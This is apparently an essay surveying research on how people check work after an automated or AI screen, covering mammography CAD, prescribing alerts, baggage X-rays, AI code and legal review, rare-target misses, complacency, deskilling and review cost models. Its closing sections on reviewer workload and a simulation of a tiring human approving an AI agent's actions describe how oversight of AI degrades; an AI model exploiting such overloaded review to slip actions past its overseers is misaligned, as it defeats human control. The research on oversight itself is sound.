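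In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine of those sets unmarked and marking only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers judged all 60 sets with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers ran a second study to find out why this was so low. In that study, 19 other readers judged the same sets without the output and recalled 68% of the cancers.

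| Type of case | Number | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers the software did not mark. Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of these cancers as readers without it. The difference was statistically significant for unmarked and wrongly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones. Readers with the software did slightly better on healthy cases.

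Readers did not seem to notice how much the software was missing. It had missed about 30% of the cancers in the original trial, and now it was missing two thirds. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. If experienced professionals can overlook such a large change, an organisation can't count on its reviewers to report that a screen has got worse.

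The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which is the main weakness of the comparison. They planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Radiologists counted as the more qualified readers in the original trial, so this imbalance should have favoured the group with the software, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The readers with the software also recalled nine percentage points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. If that gap reflects a difference between the groups, silence accounts for only about 16 of the 25 points lost on the unmarked cancers.

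*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by returning to the original trial, in which the same 50 readers had judged every case both with and without the software. It found that the average had hidden two opposite effects. The six readers best at telling cancers from healthy cases recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers when they had the software (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The other 44 readers recalled 1.6 points more of the 45 easier cancers with it.

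This is worrying for an organisation that gives the final sign-off to its best people. But the evidence is not strong. It rests on six readers, and the researchers drew the line between the groups after looking at the data. People who do unusually well on one occasion also tend to do a little worse on the next, though the researchers thought this unlikely to have had much influence.

### Prescriptions, chest X-rays and cabin baggage

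A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), did use random assignment. In it, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees worked through nine invented cases. Each case came with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The alert system was off for three cases, flagged the unsafe medicine in three, and failed to flag it in three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check a drug reference built into the program.

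Students missed 49% of the unsafe medicines when the system was off, 8% when it flagged them, and 78% when it was on but failed to flag them. The increase in misses between having no system and having one that failed to flag the medicine was statistically significant in short cases, in long ones, and in short ones with an interruption. Neither the interruption nor the length of the case made a significant difference to how often students missed what the system had failed to flag.

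Silence may not account for the whole increase. Whenever the system failed to flag the unsafe medicine, it also raised a false alert about a safe one. Some students may have focused on that alert, or assumed they had found the problem with the case.

Even so, a reasonably good alert system would be worth having. If it flagged 90% of unsafe medicines and these rates held, students would miss about 15% in total, compared with 49% without it. Students would do better without the system only if it flagged fewer than about 41%. So a fall in the reviewer's catch rate after the screen is a poor argument for abolishing the screen.

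Radiologists reacted similarly to false reassurance from AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analysed the decisions of five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI but that the researchers had chosen. Four X-rays showed lung cancer but carried the result "Normal". The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for 2.7% of these without AI, and for between 21% and 33% with it.

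This was a small test, and "Normal" is a stronger message than silence, especially since the experimenter also read each result aloud. The lowest of the three figures came from the session in which the supposed AI drew a box around anything it called abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort that they could then spend on the images without boxes. But that session always came last, so practice may also have helped.

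Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied alarms that draw attention to the wrong place. Their analysis covered 99 professional airport screeners, who searched X-ray images of cabin baggage for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detector put a red frame around possible explosives. For one group, every false alarm fell on a bag with nothing prohibited in it. For another, every false alarm was a miscue, meaning the bag held a gun or knife outside the frame. A third group had both kinds. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the two groups with miscues. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear.

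The detector was not designed to find knives, so it could not have alerted anyone to them. Many AI screens have the same limitation. If a screen flags one part of an item and the author corrects it, the reviewer may look mainly at the correction and miss a fault the screen was never set up to find.

The same study provides the best evidence that people can catch what a machine fails to flag. The detector flagged only 48 of the 64 bombs, but the three groups of screeners found between 90% and 93% of them all. Even if they found every flagged bomb, they must have found at least 60% to 70% of the rest. The screeners were trained professionals looking for something they knew well, and bombs were much more common in the test than at an airport. Their trust in the detector was low, at about 3 on a 7-point scale. Only 48 of its 80 alarms were right, and Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners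 cannot become complacent with alarms that poor. This fits Meyer's finding that people rely on the absence of an alarm only when the alarms are good.

### Language models that review code and documents

Few experiments have tested how people respond to a language model's review. The closest is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews of them. Developers started a third of the reviews from nothing and another third from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit and add to. They started the rest from a list that contained every planted problem, though the researchers presented it as the work of an AI.

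ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from one of these reviews identified a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. Those given a review kept most of what ChatGPT had found and added very little. If they had also found half of the problems it missed, as unaided reviewers did overall, they would have reached about 70%.

Developers with ChatGPT's review also concentrated on the lines of code that it had commented on. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who reviewed the code without it. They saved no time, because they had to read the AI's comments and check them against the code. The AI's review helped them report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

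ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, which is far behind today's models. A better reviewer leaves fewer problems for a person to miss, but if Meyer is right, people would also trust it more when it flags nothing. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger without repeating the experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI agents that review code, still relied on the 29-developer experiment in October 2026 for its warning against trusting AI reviews too much, which suggests that no comparable trial with newer models has appeared yet.

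*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial with documents, in which 66 law students checked debt cases where the defendant had not responded. An AI assistant marked each legal requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quoted the passages from the case file that supported its answer. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and spent about 26% less time on each requirement.

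Students with the assistant also caught at least as many defects as those without it on most requirements. For example, in 18 cases the request for judgment didn't match the original complaint, and students with the assistant caught 94% of these, compared with 61% for those without it. Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own. There were few defects, and the assistant's mistakes included wrong objections as well as wrong reassurance, so the trial doesn't show how often students catch a defect when the assistant simply says nothing about it.

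The assistant's quotations may explain much of the difference. A student who reads "Satisfied" next to a quoted sentence can check whether the sentence supports that finding. A screen that passes an item without comment gives the reviewer nothing similar to check. Students also had up to ten minutes for each case, whereas court staff have about four. Even without AI, the court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for judgment for failing these requirements, although the researchers found six that it should have rejected.

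### Hard cases, less searching or a stricter standard

People might miss what a machine has missed because those cases are hard. Alberdi and colleagues tested this by asking six senior readers to look at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. They concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software, compared with 54% without it. Hard cases help explain why both groups did badly, but not why the group using the software did worse on the same images.

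The prescribing and chest X-ray experiments also compared performance on equivalent or identical cases, so difficulty probably doesn't explain their results either. In the code reviews, however, developers may have added little to ChatGPT's list because the problems it missed were also harder for people to find, as in the earlier example of easy and hard faults.

A reviewer may also search less. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) examined how the medical students in the prescribing experiment had used the drug reference. Students who opened it spent 34% of their time reading it when the alert system was off and 27% when the system was on but wrong. Fewer students looked up the unsafe medicine when the system had failed to flag it, and those who didn't look it up were more likely to miss the problem. Overload doesn't seem to be the reason, because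 students who missed problems reported a lower mental load than those who caught them.

But reduced searching explains only part of the effect. With the system off, 35% of students missed the problem despite opening the reference page that would have revealed it, compared with 46% with the faulty system. These students still prescribed the medicine, so a record that a reviewer opened the relevant file doesn't establish that the reviewer took in its contents.

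Third, people may search as before but set a stricter standard for rejecting. A reader might notice a suspicious shadow on a mammogram and decide it is harmless because the software hasn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that this had happened in some cases. If so, readers with the software should also have recalled fewer healthy patients. They recalled 6% of the healthy patients whose mammograms were unmarked, while readers without the software recalled 12%.

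Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much of the drop a stricter standard explains. If readers with the software had become stricter but stayed just as good at telling cancers from healthy cases, a fall in their recalls of healthy unmarked cases from 12% to 6% should have come with a fall in their recalls of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%. Recalls of unmarked cancers actually fell to 21%. On this estimate, a stricter standard explains about 14 of the 25 points, and readers lost the other 11 because they searched less or judged less well.

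For cancers that the software had marked in the wrong place, the same calculation predicts a fall from 66% to 55%, and the actual figure was 53%. A stricter standard could explain nearly all of that loss. These figures are approximate because the method treats each group as a single reader and assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve. They also reflect any difference between the two groups of readers.

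For someone who runs a sign-off step, a stricter standard for objecting is harder to detect than a less thorough search. Reviewers who search less open fewer files or finish sooner, which may show up in a log. But if they search as thoroughly as before and dismiss their doubts because the screen raised no objection, the log will look the same as it did before the screen was introduced.

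## Why rare faults and long runs of good work weaken checking

A screen makes faults rare, which changes the reviewer's task even if the reviewer ignores the fact that the screen flagged nothing. In the running example, the fault rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A reviewer who handles 40 items a day would see two faults a day without the screen and about one a week with it. If the screen caught 99% of faults instead of 90%, the reviewer would see one about every nine weeks.

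Banks that use AI agents have begun to worry about this. In the American Banker article *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University warns that people who check an AI's work every day and never find anything wrong will "tune out". Psychologists have tested much the same idea, mostly with pictures.

### Rare targets and missed cancers

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

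Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the hospital's radiologists missed 15 of the 50, or 30%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible to radiologists who expected to find cancer.

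Prevalence may not account for the whole gap between the two readings, because the radiologists knew that the second was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the first, when the patients seemed real, but people may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many misses in the laboratory happen because people accidentally press the wrong key. Their volunteers searched for tools among other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and for them the prevalence of targets no longer had a significant effect on misses.

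| Experiment | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers | 7% | 30% (1% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | 30% (about 1% of images) |

Each group in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment had only ten people, who answered in under three seconds on average. Such slips may matter for someone who clicks through short approval prompts, but they are less likely to explain the radiologists' misses because, as Fleck and Mitroff point out, reading an X-ray typically takes 30 to 90 seconds.

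These experiments compare common targets with rare ones, whereas a screen makes already uncommon faults even rarer. How much that raises the miss rate depends on the shape of the relationship between prevalence and misses. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, found a logarithmic relationship in millions of searches from a mobile phone game about airport security, which would mean that each tenfold fall in prevalence raises the miss rate by a similar amount. A logarithmic curve fitted to Wolfe's two figures predicts that a fall in prevalence from 5% to 0.5% would add about 13 percentage points to the miss rate, while a straight line through them predicts only about 2.

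The straight line also has some support. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a roughly linear relationship. But most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few studies tested rates below 1%, the range a reviewer would face after a good screen.

The game also showed that people miss rare kinds of target, even when targets overall are fairly common. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the running example, any kind of fault with 14 or fewer cases among the 9,455 items would fall below that 0.15% level. If the 50 faults were split evenly among ten kinds, there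 would be five of each. These figures for missed items come from a game, and players may have missed some of the rarest items because they were harder to recognise.

### Seeing less, stopping sooner or saying no

Researchers agree that people miss rare targets more often, but they disagree about why. People may inspect less of each image before giving up, see the target but demand stronger evidence before reporting it, or stop paying attention.

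Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that people apply a stricter standard for reporting a target when targets are rare. Across 62 comparisons, rarity made people much less ready to say that a target was present, but did not significantly change their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Expertise made no reliable difference. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests that some studies with weaker results were never published.

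The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers seldom get this feedback, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on real approvals. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to put more things in the rare category. A reviewer who did this would begin rejecting items for trivial flaws. Caruso and colleagues note that visual search experiments have not reliably produced this reversal.

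A stricter standard does not seem to fully explain the radiologists' results. They wrongly recalled 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Based on the method used above for the unmarked mammograms, a stricter standard alone would have raised their miss rate from 12% to about 17%, but the rate actually rose to 30%. The 17% figure is a rough estimate, because the difference in wrong recalls was small enough to be due to chance.

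There is some eye-tracking evidence that people look at less of a display when targets are rare. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which people never looked directly at 76% of the rare targets they missed. But people also miss more targets when targets are rare even if they can't end a search early. Becker and colleagues showed this with shapes that drifted across a screen for 24 minutes, and the increase in misses was about as large as with still images. This is evidence against the usual explanation that people miss rare targets because they give up too soon.

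In a second experiment, people looked for two shapes at once, one rare and one more common. They were worse at finding the rare shape, even though they were searching the same display for both. Becker and colleagues suggest that a rare target has to stand out more before people examine it at all. If that holds for written work, asking reviewers to spend longer on each item may do little to help them catch the kinds of fault they rarely see.

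Another explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, once their attention was taken into account, knowing how rare the targets were helped little in predicting their misses. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect.

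The experiment found no clear difference in mind-wandering between the groups on searches with no target. This weakens the explanation, because if long runs without a target make minds wander, the low-prevalence group should have reported more wandering on these searches, which made up 90% of theirs. The groups did differ on searches with a target, but finding the target may itself have led people to say that they had been concentrating. People also took slightly longer to answer correctly that there was no target when their minds wandered, so a slower review isn't necessarily a more attentive one.

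Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Shorter sessions might help if reviewers' minds wander, and a list of places to look might help if they stop searching too soon. Neither would help much if reviewers see the fault and dismiss it. Planting known faults makes reviewers encounter faults more often, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tests a version of this.

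Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching images for a target. A reviewer of code or legal documents has to follow an argument and notice what is missing, and reads far fewer items in an hour. Long runs of sound work may well affect that reviewer in the same way, but the percentages in the table aren't a sound basis for predicting what share of faults the reviewer would catch.

### Long runs without a failure

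Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor a machine whose performance never varies. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

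After about 20 minutes, people using a system that performed consistently caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose system's performance kept changing. The first group included people with a consistently poor system, so people can stop checking a machine even when it isn't very good. Most AI screens are like the consistent system, since their performance changes little from day to day.

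When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied, so a reviewer with no other duties may be less vulnerable. But the monitoring-only sessions lasted just half an hour. The testers in Anthropic's trial, who were also doing coding work, refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) concluded that seeing a machine fail has a larger effect than seeing it succeed. They used a simulated life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and people could check its diagnoses against other readings. In two earlier studies they describe, which used a similar aid, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnoses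 without checking them properly.

Those participants were following an explicit diagnosis rather than relying on the absence of a warning, but the lesson about experience is still useful because reviewers rarely learn of the screen's mistakes in their normal work. In the running example, someone who has approved 2,000 passed items without hearing of a problem may have approved about ten faulty ones, yet the record looks perfect to them. Showing reviewers real faults that the screen missed would give them the experience they lack.

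Experience may not prevent every checking failure. Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked up readings that contradicted the aid's diagnosis but still accepted it, apparently without taking in what they had read.

### Being the second of two checkers

People often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1979 experiment by Latané, Williams and Harkins, people clapped and shouted less loudly when they believed others were doing so with them. A second checker has a similar excuse for doing less, because someone else has already looked.

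Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with a machine as the first checker. Forty-two people searched images of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected, with the defects it had found marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2. The catch rate was therefore 66% after the screen and 84% without one.

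Both groups inspected almost all of each board, took their time and said they had worked hard. The people working after the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention, but to a supervisor they would have appeared as diligent as the other group.

With only five defects and 21 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also can't separate a feeling of shared responsibility from trust in the robot or distraction by its marks. This distinction matters less for sign-offs than for psychology, because a reviewer working after an AI screen is exposed to several of these influences at once.

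Having people search in pairs does not reliably solve the problem of rare targets either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets. One attempt had two people work together on the same search, and it did not help. The only successful attempt used occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also led to more false alarms.

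Double-checking can still be worthwhile. In British breast screening, two readers check each mammogram, with a further review if they disagree. This finds more cancers than a single reader does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to the workload did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved. Even if each checker is a little less careful, two can catch more than one, provided the second still looks for faults. In the robot experiment, the people and the robot together found more defects than the robot alone.

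### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely sees a fault also gets little practice at recognising one. In the running example, a reviewer of 1,000 items would see about 50 faulty ones without the screen and five with it. Those five tend to be the difficult ones, so a new reviewer may never see enough ordinary faults to learn from.

The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out polyps during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used the tool for some patients and not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

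The study's 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. When they worked without AI after its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

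Critics have questioned whether this is a loss of skill. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the patients examined without AI afterwards may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to forget how to spot a polyp. They may instead have become used to waiting for the tool to point out polyps, and searched less actively when it was off.

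The study is therefore a reason to test reviewers' skills, but weak evidence about how fast those skills fade. Its doctors worked with an AI and then without it, whereas people who review AI-screened work keep reviewing after the screen has removed most of the faults. An organisation that plans to have its reviewers take over if the screen fails should test whether they can still find faults without it.

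### When less checking is the right choice

A reviewer may be right to check a reliable AI screen less. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures alone. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly among several tasks will miss a rare failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere. On their account, complacency means checking less often than the best strategy requires. To show it, a researcher has to work out that strategy and then measure how often the person checked.

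*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a simulated flight like the one in Parasuraman's experiment. In the model, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model indicated that people using automation of constant, high reliability monitored it with a strategy worse than the best one, at least initially. So the objection does not apply to everyone whom researchers have called complacent.

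The same reasoning applies to how readily a reviewer should reject an item. A rejection is worthwhile if the evidence against the item is strong enough to outweigh both the odds that it is sound and the relative cost of a mistake:

strength of evidence needed = odds that an item is sound × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed fault)

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the reviewer's observations are if the item is faulty than if it is sound. Suppose a missed fault costs $10,000 and a wrong rejection costs $500. Without the screen, the odds that an item is sound are 19 to 1, and the reviewer should reject it if the strength of evidence is at least 0.95, which is almost neutral. After the screen, the odds are 188 to 1, and the strength of evidence must be more than nine.

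This can justify a much lower catch rate. For example, a reviewer following this rule without the screen might catch 85% of faults and wrongly reject 16% of sound items. If the reviewer's ability stays the same and only the standard changes, signal detection theory gives the resulting rates.

| Reviewer's standard after the screen | Faults that go ahead | Sound items rejected | Approximate cost of mistakes |
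|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Same standard as without the screen | 8 | 1,551 | $850,000 |
| Standard adjusted to the lower fault rate | 27 | 160 | $350,000 |

The adjusted standard catches only 45% of the faults, but it is the cheapest of the three options. Keeping the old standard would cost more than having no reviewer. The adjusted standard saves about $15 an item compared with having no reviewer, so the sign-off is worth having only if a review costs less than that.

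An organisation could call this reviewer complacent only if it showed that the catch rate had fallen below 45% with no matching fall in wrong rejections, or that the reviewer's threshold for rejecting work did not fit the real consequences of mistakes. A fault that causes a disaster calls for a far lower threshold than one that costs $10,000.

Even the strict reviewer in this example rejects faulty items about 27 times as often as sound ones, so limited attention cannot justify rubber-stamping. If a real review uses more resources than it saves, the organisation has a reason to drop the sign-off or review only some items, and to say openly that it has done so.

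## Giving reviewers enough time for the volume of work

Even attentive reviewers can't check work properly if it arrives faster than they can read it. An AI screen reduces the number of faults much more than it reduces the volume of work. In the running example, the screen removes 90% of the faults but only about 5% of the items, because nearly everything that arrives is sound. Even a screen that caught every fault would leave people 9,405 items to approve.

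### How many minutes each item gets

If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking the 9,455 items takes about 1,576 hours. Suppose they all arrive in one week, and the organisation has ten reviewers who can each spend 35 hours on them:

minutes per item = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ items = 10 × 35 × 60 ÷ 9,455 = 2.2

The organisation would need about 45 reviewers to give every item ten minutes. Ten reviewers can check 2,100 items properly or look quickly at all of them.

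Reviewers have even less time per item if AI systems produce the work and get faster. This table assumes that the fault rate and the screen's performance stay the same.

| Items that arrive in the week | Items that reach the reviewers | Faults among them | Time per item with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,455 | 50 | 2.2 minutes | 45 |
| 20,000 | 18,910 | 100 | 1.1 minutes | 90 |
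| 50,000 | 47,275 | 250 | 27 seconds | 225 |

If output grows fivefold and the number of reviewers stays the same, review time can fall from two minutes to 27 seconds without anyone deciding to cut it. Growth of that size is realistic. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that software engineers' code commits (saved sets of changes) at Anthropic rose fivefold in six months. Commits vary in size, so the amount of code to review may have grown by more or less than that.

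*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates by department. Reading a week of agent output would take one person 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

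The researchers calculated these reading times from the amount of text that agents produced, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute, rather than timing anyone. At that speed, 424 hours comes to about 6.4 million words. The estimates may be too low for a reviewer, because checking an argument or a program takes longer than reading it. But much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to approve, so a sign-off step would receive only part of the text.

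The study also found that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. This could put pressure on reviewers, since an idle agent is easier to notice than a missed fault. The agents also don't help people decide what to read first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that they raise trivial requests and emergencies with the same level of concern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar problem for individual users, who often approve everything or turn the prompts off because frequent prompts stall the agent. But it offers this as background and does not measure how often it happens.

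### When a check is worth its cost

More reviewers are not always the answer, because some checks cost more than they save. Checking an item pays if:

fault rate × catch rate × loss from a fault > cost of the check

For a reviewer who works after a screen, the fault rate and the catch rate must both be the ones that apply after the screen. In the running example, the fault rate after the screen is 0.53%. If a fault causes an average loss of $5,000, a perfect check is worth about $26 an item. A check that costs $10 pays if the reviewer catches half the faults, which saves about $13, but not if the reviewer catches 30%, which saves about $8. The break-even catch rate is 38%. Without the screen, when 5% of items were faulty, the same check would pay at any catch rate above 4%.

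Wrong rejections increase the share of faults a reviewer must catch to be worth the cost. If a reviewer rejects 1% of the sound items, and each wrong rejection costs $500, these mistakes add about $5 to the cost of each check. Even a reviewer who catches half the faults then costs more than they save.

A hurried check may still be worthwhile because it is cheap. If ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10, 2.2 minutes costs $2.22, and the shorter check pays for itself if it catches more than about 8% of faults. Checking every item hurriedly may also be the best use of limited time. If the ten reviewers gave ten minutes each to 2,100 items chosen at random and caught half the faults in them, they would stop between five and six faults. They would stop more by skimming all 9,455 items, as long as they caught at least 12% of the faults. An organisation would have to measure what its reviewers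 catch in two minutes, because it can't get that figure from the rule.

So a reviewer who skims may be acting sensibly, but problems start when the organisation calls the result a full review. If the skim catches 20% of the 50 faults, the other 40 go ahead under a reviewer's name. Customers who hear that a person reviews every item will probably imagine something closer to the ten-minute check. The team that runs the screen may make the same mistake and let more doubtful items through, expecting reviewers to catch them. If one of the 40 faults does serious damage, the organisation may blame the reviewer who signed, although the managers who set the workload made most of those misses inevitable.

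The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a fault costs a customer $4,000 and the organisation $1,000, a perfect check saves the organisation only about $5 an item. The $10 check therefore always loses the organisation money, but it is worthwhile for the customer and the organisation combined if it catches more than 38% of faults.

The average loss also has to include rare disasters. If one of the 50 faults would cost $1 million and the rest $5,000 each, the average loss is about $25,000, and the $10 check pays for itself if the reviewer catches just 8% of faults. This assumes the reviewer is as likely to catch the disastrous fault as any other. An organisation that leaves such faults out of its estimate, perhaps because none has happened yet, will conclude that checking is a waste of money.

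### What time pressure does to judgement

Time pressure leaves reviewers less time to look, and it can also make them more willing to let a machine decide. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

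The improvement makes sense because people with plenty of time sometimes overrule a good aid and do worse than the aid would have done alone. A 2013 follow-up suggested that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

This offers only limited reassurance about sign-offs, because overall accuracy can hide missed faults. A hurried reviewer who approved everything the screen didn't flag might well be more accurate overall than a careful one who sometimes rejected sound work, but would let through every fault the screen missed. A second check exists to catch the first one's mistakes, so the relevant measure is how often people catch the machine's errors when they are short of time.

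In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, people chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice, and had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they detected fewer of the errors in the advice. This is evidence that roughly halving the time weakens the human check, though some of the drop may come from having less time to examine the options, with no change in how much people trusted the advice.

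Pressure doesn't always change how people work, however. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), people used a planning tool to match missiles to missions, and had to hurry when the requirements changed towards the end of the task. They used the tool significantly more often under this pressure, but the experiment found no statistically significant change in their problem-solving strategies. Using a tool more often doesn't necessarily mean trusting it without checking. Interruptions, another kind of pressure, made no significant difference to how often the medical students in the prescribing experiment missed what the alert system had failed to flag.

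These time-pressure experiments observed real people, but in simulated tasks where the machine gave advice or did part of the work. None of them tested what happens when a hurried person receives an item that a machine has passed without comment. Pressure would probably increase reliance on the machine there too, since approving the item is usually quickest. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be, and Tatasciore and Loft's comparison of 12 seconds with 25 is weak evidence about the difference between two minutes and ten.

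### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as they work through a queue, adding low-risk items to it can make them miss more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this in a simulation of a person who approves an AI agent's actions. An automated guard scores the risk of each action, lets the low-scoring ones go ahead and sends the rest to the reviewer. The AI screen in the running example, by contrast, can't let anything go ahead unless a person approves it.

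The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and begins to tire after a set number of reviews, called the capacity:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action stays at 100% until the reviewer reaches capacity, then falls by two percentage points with each review to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews and, on average, one in five from the 90th onwards.

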